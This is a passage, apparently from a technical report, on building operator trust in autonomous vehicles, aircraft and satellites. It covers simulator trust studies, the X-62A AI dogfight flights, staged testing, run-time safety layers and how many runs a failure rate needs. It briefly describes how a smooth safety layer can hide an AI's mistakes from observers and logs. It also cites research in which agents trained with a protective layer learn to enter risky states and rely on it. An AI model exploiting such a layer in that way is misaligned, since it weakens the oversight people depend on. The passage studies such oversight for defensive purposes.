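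It is hard to compare people's trust in a real robot with their trust in a simulated one. In *Virtual reality check*, Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023) had a wheeled robot guide 30 people through an art gallery. Ten people met the real robot, ten met it through a virtual-reality headset, and ten steered through the gallery on a screen with a gamepad. Their average trust scores were 84, 79 and 82 out of 100, respectively, and did not differ significantly. However, the experiment had only about a 15% chance of detecting a difference of the size it observed, and answers to the trust questionnaire were not very consistent with one another.

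Plomin and colleagues also measured how far people stayed from the robot, which researchers sometimes treat as a sign of trust. On the way to the first painting, people stayed an average of 0.74 metres from the real robot, 0.98 metres in virtual reality and 1.98 metres on the screen. By the fifth painting, the distances no longer differed significantly. The early gap probably had more to do with the controls than with trust. Six of the ten people in the screen group had never used a gamepad, and some people stayed back to fit both the robot and the painting into view. Measuring distance only at the start could have led a researcher to mistake unfamiliarity with the controls for distrust.

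### What could explain the disagreement

Trust probably depends in large part on what people see the machine do. In the two Land Rover trials, researchers gave the simulator and the real vehicle the same decision-making software and programmed both to give way in the same situations. People saw nearly the same behaviour in both settings, which would explain their similar ratings if trust depends mainly on performance. But a simulator can fail to reproduce behaviour that would change an operator's trust. If a simulated car always stayed in its lane on tight curves, Walker and colleagues' drivers would have had no reason from their own experience to trust it less there. Any resulting difference in trust would come from the sim-to-real gap and have little to do with the machine's physical presence.

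The campus trials also involved little danger, so they removed most of the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust, as a simulator does. Morgan and colleagues' vehicle never exceeded 20 miles per hour, a safety driver could take control, and passengers could ask for an emergency stop. Parkin and colleagues wanted cyclists and pedestrians to meet the vehicle themselves, but safety and insurance rules prevented it. If neither setting put people at much risk, the similar ratings don't show how people would respond when a mistake could hurt them. In Strauch and colleagues' study, passengers in real traffic watched an autonomous car more closely than a manual one, and this difference was much weaker in the simulator.

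Bodily sensations can affect trust without revealing anything about capability. A fixed simulator shows acceleration that the body doesn't feel, which can make people sick, and Morgan and colleagues say that jerky movement at some junctions may also have affected ratings. Real motion can affect trust too. Parkin and colleagues cite a trial of an automated shuttle in which passengers reported more trust at the lower of two speeds and when they faced forwards, although the direction they faced had no bearing on the shuttle's competence. If operators will ride in the vehicle, planners should find out how its motion affects their trust. Remote operators won't feel that motion in service, so feeling it in a demonstration could mislead them.

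Taking part may matter too, although there is less evidence for this. Plomin and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found differences between real and on-screen robots because many used photographs or recordings, whereas their own screen version let people interact with the robot. In Parkin and colleagues' road trial, people who watched from the pavement gave about the same ratings as those who rode in the vehicle, but the riders didn't control anything, so both groups were spectators. An operator who has to decide when to intervene learns about their own reactions as well as the machine, which they can't do by watching a recording.

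Some of the disagreement may arise because self-reports miss differences that show up in behavior. Esterwood and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis in which physical robots had stronger effects than virtual ones on objective measures, but not on self-reports. The findings on passengers' gaze fit this pattern. The pattern is not settled, however, because Esterwood and colleagues did not find such an effect on observed engagement, and the type of measurement did not explain the results in the preprint.

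Li's finding about persuasion also suggests that a physical demonstration could raise trust simply because the robot is in the room, regardless of how well it performs. Most of that research concerns robots in social settings, though, and a drone on a runway may not have the same effect.

### From members of the public to trained crews

Nearly all these participants differ from military pilots or spacecraft controllers. Most of Morgan and colleagues' volunteers had answered an advertisement for an earlier study about autonomous vehicles and may have liked new technology. *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating* warns that someone who joins a study to try autonomous driving may be unwilling to switch the automation off at all. A squadron under orders to attend will include people who are reluctant to use automation, and some who think the machine will take their jobs.

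The tasks differ even more. In the two Land Rover trials, people rated a vehicle that never needed them to intervene. A trained operator is responsible for the result, often has other work at the same time, and knows from experience how the task should look. That knowledge could make a crew quicker to notice when a simulated aircraft handles unrealistically. Years of simulator training could also make a crew take simulated failures more seriously than the public would. The road and robot experiments can't show which effect is stronger. Experiments that measure pilots' trust in live flight are closer to the trained operator's situation.

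Some findings should still apply as warnings about method. Unfamiliar controls or a jerky start can distract anyone, and averages can hide opposite changes within any group. Trust was much the same in a simulator and on the road, but that finding came from slow vehicles, few people and almost no danger, so it needs a new test before it is applied elsewhere. Walker and colleagues' result is useful mainly as a reason to ask crews about each situation separately. Their 20-minute session does not show how long a pilot needs.

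### Matching the medium to the need

Where the evidence comes from is a separate question from how the crew receives it. A recording of a real landing is physical evidence even though the crew watches it on a screen, so people can benefit from a trial they did not attend. A simulator lets the crew take part, but what they learn is only as accurate as the simulator's model.

Recordings may be better than attendance for learning a machine's success rate. Of the 40 wet-runway landings described above, four failed. A crew that attends three of the 40, picked at random, has a 72% chance of seeing only successes. The same crew could watch recordings of all 40 in an afternoon and be told the wind speed and the reason for each failure. The recordings show the success rate only if nobody removes the embarrassing runs. A promotional film of the best landing is no more informative than a rehearsed flight,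 and probably less, since the crew can't see what the editor left out.

| What the crew needs | Suitable medium | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| To learn how often the system succeeds | Recordings and results of all the real runs | Nobody has selected the runs |
| To practise spotting trouble and taking over | Simulator | Real runs confirm the system's behaviour and timing |
| To experience a failure that is too dangerous to stage | Simulator | Instructors explain which parts rest on a model |
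| To learn how the machine's motion, noise or closeness affects their judgement | Real machine | The crew will ride in it or work near it |
| To check that trust formed elsewhere holds up | Real machine | The crew supervises it and can intervene |

Trust ratings from a simulator mean little without some preparation. Crews should practise until they can use the controls without difficulty, and planners should exclude the first event of each session from the measurements. They should also record who drops out and why. Engineers should add any quirks seen in real runs, such as drifting on curves, to the simulator before crews train there.

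An in-person demonstration is worthwhile when something that could change the crew's minds is found only on the real machine, or when planners need to see how the crew behaves with something at stake. It takes staff as well as money. Morgan and colleagues needed a safety driver, marshals around the circuit and two or three researchers in a control centre. In Parkin and colleagues' trial, 110 of the 134 participants completed at least two simulator circuits, but only 95 completed two on the road. Weather, technical faults and people's availability all caused losses. A programme with only a few places at the range should give them to the operators who will work closest to the machine, and send everyone else the complete recordings.

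A planner who doubts that attendance adds anything can test it. All the operators receive the same briefing and rate the same list of situations. Some then watch the recordings, others attend the trial, and a third group does neither until the comparison is over. Everyone rates the situations again straight afterwards and two weeks later, then supervises the real system with a safety pilot on board. Walker and colleagues had no briefing-only group. Before starting, the planner should decide how large a difference would justify the cost of attendance, because a small study that finds "no significant difference" may have had too few people to detect one. The planner should also compare when each group takes over from the system.

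## Moving from simulation to the real platform in stages

Once an autonomous system runs on a real machine, its mistakes can hurt someone, so test teams start where the software can do little harm. They give it more control, or let people come closer, only when earlier results support it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI systems that act on their surroundings, offer this as a general heuristic. A system should get more scope only where there is evidence that its authority has limits, that people can detect its failures and recover from them, and that human control works.

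Exposure can grow because the software controls more of the vehicle, because other people are nearer, or because the manoeuvres are more violent. A team that changes all of these at once will struggle to tell which one caused a problem. For an uncrewed aircraft that developers first test with a crew on board, a cautious order might be:

| Stage | Purpose | Who is at risk | What protects them | What the team must show before moving on |
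|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Find failures and choose a version to fly | Nobody | Nothing real moves | The version meets written pass marks and keeps to every safety limit |
| Hardware in the loop | Test timing, data formats and the takeover switch | Almost nobody | The aircraft stays on the ground | The software reads its inputs correctly, and the switch works every time |
| Shadow running | Compare the software's choices with the crew's | The crew, as on any flight | The software controls nothing | Its choices are sound in the situations that matter |
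| In control, with virtual traffic | See how the software handles the real machine | The crew and people below | Safety pilot, automatic limits, spare altitude | The aircraft stays within limits, and engineers can explain differences from simulation |
| In control, near a real aircraft | Test behaviour around another crew | Both crews | The same, plus a minimum separation | Safety holds as the encounters get harder |
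| Realistic tasks with the intended operators | Test the system as people will use it | Operators and bystanders | Limits and procedures from the earlier stages | The evidence that entry into service requires |

In shadow running, the software works out what it would do, and somebody else flies. Few programmes go through every row in this order.

### The X-62A flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) is the best-known attempt to take learned software from simulated dogfights to real ones. DARPA's *ACE* page describes a plan to run increasingly realistic experiments while measuring and calibrating pilots' trust. The plan called for flights on subscale aircraft after the AlphaDogfight Trials, but the team skipped that stage and went directly to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition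 from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), this saved a year or more.

ACE and an Air Force programme on longer-range combat shared 12 flights from 1 to 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Both programmes' agents flew a real aircraft against simulated opponents. ACE's agents dogfought computer-generated aircraft, and the other programme's agents fought an adversary beyond visual range. An agent could therefore misjudge its distance from an opponent without hitting anyone, although it still had to stay inside real airspace boundaries. A safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong.

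Four developers flew ACE agents that month. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which DARPA's announcement doesn't describe. Shield AI, one of the developers, gives an example from early test flights in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots found that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, and they suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance. Engineers added the rule to the training, and Shield AI claims that precision and safety improved immediately. The company sells this software and gives no figures, so the example shows more about how pilots' comments reached the engineers than about the size of the sim-to-real gap.

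In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The encounters began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones and ended with nose-to-nose passes. This order makes sense because the human attacker can largely decide how close the aircraft get when the software is defending, whereas both aircraft are closing in a nose-to-nose pass. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes the test pilot school's deputy commandant as saying that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart on a collision course would have met in about 1.1 seconds.

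Flight rules also reduced the risk. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet among the criteria for breaking off an engagement. The Department of Defense says the team also tested whether agents obeyed combat training rules, avoided the ground and other aircraft, and kept clear lines of fire. The AlphaDogfight simulation omitted some of these rules and let agents exceed the F-16's structural limits. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that developers added those limits shortly before the live tests. Agents fly differently when they must respect structural limits, so the earlier 5-0 score was weak evidence about the agents in the live tests. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said an agent could fly the X-62A only after it had shown that it could routinely do so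 safely.

Official accounts report 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, but Overt Defense reports 21 tests before the dogfights began. The total probably leaves out some of the 12 shared December flights, since some of those belonged to the other programme. Calculating a reliable failure rate would require a list of flights and engagements.

### Who won, and why no takeovers proves less than it seems

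Officials did not publish the score. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that they cited national security and said only that the agents had "performed well in general". The closest thing to a result is a December 2023 remark by Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force. After a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed combat, he said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He didn't explain the structure or make clear whether he meant flights, simulations or both.

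Hefron argued that asking who won misses much of what the flights tested. He is right about safety, because an agent that loses every engagement but never breaks a rule has still flown safely. But a pilot deciding whether to leave a dogfight to the software also needs to know how often it wins. Those results are classified, so the public record supports a claim about safe flying much better than a claim about fighting. Pilots who can see the results may have good grounds for a stronger view.

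Officials reported that safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI during the dogfights. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, notes that the pilots could disengage the AI independently of the software. This is real evidence because trained test pilots were aboard with their own lives at stake, could have stopped the AI, and saw no need to. DARPA also says that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight.

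The claim covers only the dogfights, though, not the flights that led up to them. It also counts only takeovers by pilots. The X-62A has an automatic safety trip system, and a run ended by such a system is a disengagement even if nobody touches the switch. The official accounts of the dogfights do not report whether or how often this happened. Zero takeovers in 200 engagements would mean much more than zero in 10, but Breaking Defense describes a series of trials over a couple of weeks without giving the number of engagements.

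A safety pilot may also fail to intervene for lack of time. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and that warning clearly applies when a collision is 1.1 seconds away. To test whether the pilot has effective control, engineers can insert an unexpected fault while the aircraft has plenty of altitude and only virtual traffic around it, then record how long the pilot takes to notice the fault and regain control. If that takes two seconds, separation rules have to leave more than two seconds. These tests should come before the first encounter with a real aircraft.

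Records of takeovers should also state why the crew took control. In Have Remy, a 2025 project that used the X-62A to test missile evasion, the crew took control after every run, whether the agent had dodged the simulated missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. A raw count would combine routine handovers with worrying ones.

### Pass marks and changing software

Shield AI gives unusually specific criteria for deciding when its agents are ready to fly. An agent had to score a kill in more than 90% of matches it began on the offensive, and could be destroyed in less than 10% of defensive matches. The company also assessed how smoothly the agent used the controls and how accurately it fired. Developers tested agents in simulation, then with real aircraft hardware on the ground, and finally in supervised flight.

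Numbers like these are useful because the team commits to them before it sees the results. They still need a stated set of opponents and starting positions, since reaching 90% against a weak opponent is easy. Shield AI's safety threshold, "near-zero" violations, is too vague for anyone to tell when a system has failed it. A better threshold would specify each limit, the number of runs, and how many violations of each limit the team will accept.

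Have Remy advanced its agents through low-, medium- and high-fidelity simulators. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin started with dozens of agents and that at least five of them flew in about half a dozen live flights. Before those flights, test pilot students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents perform the planned manoeuvres. This gives a crew something to compare the flight with. In the air, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down to go left, and the crew floated in their seats under negative g, which a fixed simulator can't reproduce.

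Lockheed Martin says that more than 100 test points demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer", but The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether engineers retrained the agents between flights. The agents' success in the air is evidence about the simulator that trained them if they stayed the same, but if engineers kept correcting them with flight data, the later successes show mainly that the corrections worked.

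In ACE, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes nearly daily reprogramming of the agents. In the Air Force's parallel programme, engineers could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. Fast repair is a good reason to fly early, but because the software kept changing, the 21 flights did not all test the same system. Under one readiness scale for machine learning, any change after deployment sends a system back from level 9 to level 7.

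A workable rule is to repeat the simulation and ground tests after every change, then run a short, fixed set of flight tests before trying anything harder. The team should stop changing the software before a demonstration for operators and tell them which version they are watching. Otherwise, operators may come to trust one version of the software but later supervise a different one.

### Surrogates with a pilot on board

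Like the X-62A, the University of Iowa's L-29 two-seat jet trainers serve as surrogates for uncrewed aircraft. In a 2024 Lockheed Martin trial, AI sent commands to the autopilots of two L-29s while a controller in another jet assigned their targets. ACE also used L-29s to study pilots' trust.

The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* gives the main reasons for putting a pilot in an aircraft that stands in for an uncrewed one. US aviation rules heavily restrict uncrewed flights, and a pilot on board adds a margin of safety and can speed up testing. However, the pilot is exposed to any software fault. A small uncrewed aircraft in empty airspace puts fewer people at risk but moves less like a fighter.

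Evidence from a surrogate carries over best for parts that the final vehicle will share, such as the decision-making software, the radio link and the operator's touchscreen. It is a poor guide to anything that depends on the airframe. Flights in an L-29 can show that two agents divide targets sensibly, but not that the eventual drone can make the turns they command. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A set-up did not include real-world sensors, contested environments, non-cooperative adversaries or missions beyond air-to-air combat. The flights therefore did not settle whether an agent can fight with imperfect information, one of the main doubts about the AlphaDogfight result. According to the paper, a successor programme, AI Reinforcements, is expected to address partial information.

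The safety pilot can also make it harder to measure trust in the software. A controller who sends an L-29 towards another aircraft knows that the pilot can prevent a collision, so a controller who seems relaxed may be trusting the pilot rather than the software. Planners should ask controllers how much they trust the software alone and how much they trust it with a safety pilot, then ask again when the aircraft flies without one.

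### When nobody can go on board

A small satellite can't carry a safety pilot or be landed to fix a fault. *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) proposes a procedure for such cases and applies part of it to LIME, a satellite about 30 centimetres long. Whitney and Melville trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The agent chose between three actions: drift (cancel any tasks), charge (turn the solar panels to the sun) and desaturate (slow the spinning wheels that turn the satellite, before they reach their maximum speed).

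| Phase | What happens | State of the work in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train and test the agent on a digital twin, a simulation built to match the satellite | Carried out |
| 2 | Sample its decisions and explain them in terms operators understand | Carried out, with poor results |
| 3 | Test the software on an engineering model on the ground | Carried out |
| 4 | Test it on the satellite in orbit, without command authority | Carried out, and revealed data errors |
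| 5 | Let it recommend actions, each of which a human approves | Future work |
| 6 | Let it act alone on types of action that humans have approved in advance | Future work |

Before launch, several tests can partly replace a physical trial. The engineering model shows whether the software runs on the right kind of computer and communicates with the rest of the satellite. Whitney and Melville also suggest feeding the agent recorded data from a comparable satellite, so that operators can judge its choices. They recommend sanity checks with an obvious answer as well, such as whether the agent chooses to charge when the battery is nearly empty and the panels face away from the sun.

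The agent's early decisions looked random even in clear cases. The researchers made the simulation harsher by reducing the battery capacity and the permitted wheel speed, so that a careless agent would fail sooner. After retraining, the agent drifted regardless of the satellite's condition.

Running the software in orbit was reasonably defensible, even though it looks like a failure to stop at phase 2. Even a poor agent can help to test the connections around it, and this one could not command anything. During the orbital run, the researchers found that some measurements reached the agent in the wrong columns and that some units didn't match those in the simulation. Better ground tests might have caught both errors. Continuing past phase 2 would have been a more serious problem if anyone had treated phase 4 as evidence that the agent was nearly ready to take control.

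Shadow running can make a bad agent look good. Suppose operators review 1,000 moments, of which 950 call for drifting and 50 for charging or slowing the wheels. An agent that always drifts agrees with the operators 95% of the time but fails in all 50 cases where the right action could save the satellite. Operators therefore need a separate score for each kind of decision. Shadow running also doesn't test feedback, because the agent's choices don't change what its sensors report next. A good score supports moving to phase 5, in which a person checks each action, but is not enough for phase 6.

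The team must also be able to reconstruct what happened. LIME's first set-up produced more data than the satellite could send down, so the researchers kept only the agent's outputs. They could then no longer reliably match its decisions to the conditions it was responding to. A higher data limit later let them restore the missing fields.

### Readiness levels for trusted autonomy in space

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes a space programme's progress on two scales, one for the autonomy and one for the trust that designers, testers and operators place in it. The scales are similar to NASA's older technology readiness levels, which run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in missions. The paper illustrates both with a satellite that learns to dock with another. Operators begin to judge the system directly at trust level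 5.

| Level | Autonomy in the docking example | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Runs on a ground surrogate for the spacecraft | An operator finds its performance acceptable and understandable in simulation |
| 6 | Runs on the actual hardware with normal and abnormal inputs | The same, in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A satellite in orbit practises with a simulated partner | The same, in the operational environment |
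| 8 | Two real satellites approach and dock, with permission for each phase | The same, across many conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | Has succeeded in missions for several programmes | The whole community of operators accepts and understands it |

A useful step between the simulated partner and the real approach is to fly two satellites 50 kilometres apart while their software treats the distance as 1 kilometre. The thrusters and sensors are real, but an error of a few hundred metres does no harm. In 2005, by contrast, NASA's DART spacecraft collided with the satellite it was supposed to approach.

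NASA has gained trust gradually on Mars too. In December 2009, almost six years after the Opportunity rover landed, NASA gave it AEGIS, software that picks rocks for a rover to study. By then the main mission was over and the team could accept more risk. Operators let AEGIS carry out more and more of the steps in planning an observation before they let it make one. The Curiosity rover has used AEGIS routinely since 2016.

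Rating trust and maturity on separate scales reveals mismatches between them. High trust in an immature system indicates overconfidence, and low trust in a mature one indicates underconfidence. A single "maturity" number would hide both. It would also wrongly place LIME's agent, which was running in orbit, at level 7, even though the agent had not convincingly shown the basic operation that level 3 requires.

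The levels are weaker as pass marks because they contain no success rates, and level 4 requires a "relatively small but sufficient" number of scenarios. The software description at level 7 repeats the one at level 3, including the early prototypes, although level 6 already requires flight-standard code. This looks like an editing mistake that a programme adopting the scale should correct. The trust scale has a more serious problem, because it rises with acceptance. If operators watch a docking trial and rightly conclude that the system can't cope with glare, their trust is better calibrated, but the programme may still not advance past level 7. Planners should record what operators expect under each condition alongside the level.

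### Protections that hide errors

Many programmes put a protective layer, called run-time assurance, between the autonomy and the vehicle to check each command and replace or adjust the unsafe ones. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one such layer, Guardrails, on the X-62A in September 2024. A human pilot gave the commands and was asked to try to break the limits. In one test he tried to fly through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then a floor at 18,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between them. It passed all 14 test points, although the force on the aircraft briefly exceeded a limit of 4 g by a fraction of a g. It is sensible to test the layer against a human pilot first, because a team should know that it works before relying on it to contain an AI.

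Guardrails does not simply switch the pilot off. It continuously predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as a level turn away from the boundary, and calculates h, the smallest safety margin along that path. It then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

This holds while h is zero or more. The constant β sets how early the backup begins to affect the command. λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has control, and rises to 1 at the edge, where h is 0 and the backup has full control. With β = 1 and a margin of h = 0.7, λ is about 0.5, so a pilot who asks for 4 g when the backup would use 2 g gets 3 g.

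One aim of the altitude test was that the pilot should feel no abrupt change. That smoothness is good for flying, but it could mislead observers at a demonstration. If an AI commanded a descent below the altitude floor, they could see only a gentle levelling-off and would credit the AI with a correction that Guardrails had made. No safety pilot would touch the switch, and the log would show no takeover.

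The same thing can happen in training. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* that agents trained with a protective layer can come to depend on it, entering risky states and waiting for it to act, unless each intervention reduces their reward. The programme's prototype display for satellite operators addresses this by showing both the action the agent chose and the action the satellite took. Test teams should log both actions, along with λ or its equivalent, and report how often and how strongly the layer intervened. Whitney and Melville cite a simulation study in which the protective layer activated 6.85% of the time with a rule-based controller and never with a learned one, though the two might look equally safe from outside.

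Operators will use the agent and its safety layer together, so it is fair to demonstrate them together. But the system's safety then depends on the layer having the right limits and good data. A team can find out what happens without those by running the agent in simulation with the layer off.

### Skipping a stage for a deadline

Both ACE and the satellite project left something out to save time. LIME has no thrusters and slows its wheels with magnetic coils, but its digital twin used thrusters. The researchers tried to add the coils but kept getting errors, and with limited time they went ahead without them. They reasoned that the agent chose only general actions and so didn't depend on the hardware. This argument is only partly convincing, because coils usually take much longer than thrusters to slow the wheels, and an agent that learned with thrusters may start slowing them too late.

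ACE's decision to skip the subscale flights is easier to defend. The programme could investigate many of the same questions with the X-62A, which was much closer to the intended aircraft. The decision meant that the programme's first flights with AI in control had people on board, but the X-62A's safety pilot and automatic trips replaced some of the protection that an empty aircraft would have given. In its announcement, DARPA justifies the decision by the time saved and the chance to collect data in real flight conditions, but does not explain what the smaller aircraft were supposed to establish.

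A planner under the same pressure can write down the question that the missing stage would have answered and name another test that will answer it. If there is none, the software should keep the authority it had at the previous stage, however close the deadline is. Operators who attend the next trial should hear which question is still unanswered before they get in.

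## Working out how many runs are enough

A rule for moving to the next stage, such as "no failures in flight", means little unless it specifies how many flights. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft has made 21 landings, all successful, and its developer wants the crew to leave landings to it. (Officials also reported 21 test flights for the X-62A, though engineers kept changing its software.) Before relying on the aircraft, the crew should ask how high its failure rate could be and still allow 21 successful landings in a row.

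### What a clean record rules out

If each landing fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. An aircraft with a 5% failure rate has a 34% chance of completing 21 landings without a failure, so the record is compatible with that rate. With a 20% failure rate, the chance is below 1%.

Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a good record no more than 5% of the time. The boundary is the value of p that satisfies

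(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 21 landings, p is about 13%, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that, but can't claim anything stronger from these landings alone. The 95% means that the method wrongly rules out the true failure rate at most one time in 20, not that this aircraft has a 95% chance of being good enough.

Solving the same equation for n gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up. When p is small, this is close to 3 ÷ p. The last column below uses the corresponding calculation for a record with one failure.

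| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These run counts are enough to support the claim, but a system that meets the limit may still fail the test. If the limit is 1% and the aircraft's true failure rate is 0.5%, the aircraft has only a 22% chance of completing 299 landings without a failure. Allowing one failure in 473 landings raises the chance of passing to 32%. A planner who expects a system to be only slightly better than the limit should schedule many more runs and decide in advance how many failures to allow.

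### How trials break the assumptions

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, the test conditions are representative of service, and the software doesn't change. Real trials often break all three assumptions, usually in ways that make the system look better than it is.

Suppose the aircraft always fails when the crosswind exceeds 15 knots, never fails otherwise, and meets such wind on one day in five. Its failure rate in service is 20%. A team that makes 30 landings on one randomly chosen day has an 80% chance of a clean record, and the formula would then put the failure rate below 10%. If the team made one landing on each of 30 randomly chosen days, it would get a clean record only about once in 800 attempts. Landing 30 times on the same day tests the weather only once. The team can't detect this mistake from the results, because 30 successes look the same either way. Using the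 same battery, runway or safety pilot throughout can cause a similar problem.

Test conditions also limit what the runs can show. After 299 clean daylight landings, a team can rule out a 1% failure rate in daylight. But if one landing in ten will be at night and nobody has tested those, the overall failure rate could still be almost 11%. Drawing test conditions at random from those expected in service would solve this, but teams tend to fly when the weather is good and the range is available.

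The count has to restart after a software update, and this can mislead a team that changes the software after every failure. Suppose the changes achieve nothing and the aircraft still fails 10% of the time. The team will eventually get 29 clean landings in a row, after about 200 landings on average, and this will look like proof that the failure rate is below 10%. The team should decide the length of each series in advance and report the abandoned series too.

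The developer also has to define a failure before the runs start. If it left out three landings that the safety pilot abandoned, and all three were going wrong, the real record is 3 failures in 24 landings. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 13% to 29%.

### RAND's calculation for road vehicles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this approach to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They treated each mile as a run. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

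That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to estimate the cars' failure rate and to show that they are safer than human drivers:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
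| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The precision of a failure-rate estimate depends on how many failures the team sees. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96 failures, for any system. A drone that fails once in 100 flights would need about 9,600 flights.

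For the comparison with human drivers, let h be the human failure rate per mile and r the car's. The distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about r × (2.49 ÷ (h − r))². A small improvement therefore takes a great many miles to prove. If driverless cars had 5% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that cars were safe, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they went on sale. They also mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At that level, the aircraft's 21 clean landings would support a failure rate below 3.2%, so two suppliers quoting 3% and 13% could have the same evidence and be using different confidence levels.

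### What driverless fleets have shown since

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has driven almost the distance in RAND's most favourable case. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. According to the company, its cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers over the same distance. They had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected for human drivers.

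Strong evidence on injuries arrived much earlier than that. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined 7.14 million driverless miles up to October 2023. An early version of their results gives 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers, or about 3 crashes over the full distance where human drivers would be expected to have 20. The peer-reviewed version put the reduction at 80%, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), down from 85% in the early one. RAND had estimated that 161 million miles would be needed for injuries, but it assumed that the cars were only 20% better than human drivers. A larger difference takes fewer miles to detect, as does a higher injury rate, and the rate in Waymo's cities was higher than the national rate that RAND used.

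Independent researchers have also found a large reduction. In a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions in federal crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, at the rate of 4.06 per million miles that Smart Cities Dive quotes from the study. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

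Dividing these miles into smaller groups quickly weakens the evidence. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was too small to show whether the cars are better or worse.

Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The Arizona news article *Data* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after being struck by another car. RAND's benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, so this one would count, and a single death raises the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

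The fleet results depend on the same assumptions as the 21 landings. Waymo's average pools many software releases, so it may not describe the latest one. Its cities get little snow, and its comparison leaves out freeways. In May 2026 the company paused freeway service to fix how its cars handled construction zones, a problem that a good record on city streets could not have ruled out.

The human benchmark is another difficulty, because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Someone deciding whether to hand over the driving needs a comparison with their own record in similar conditions. Limiting the benchmark to drivers of newer cars brings it slightly closer to that, though it can still include drunk drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of newer cars and 92% fewer than human drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing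 of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

Waymo collected these miles while running the service, so they don't overturn RAND's conclusion about proof before release. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them. Most military and space programmes will never have nearly as much experience to draw on as Waymo.

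### Using a few real runs to correct many simulated ones

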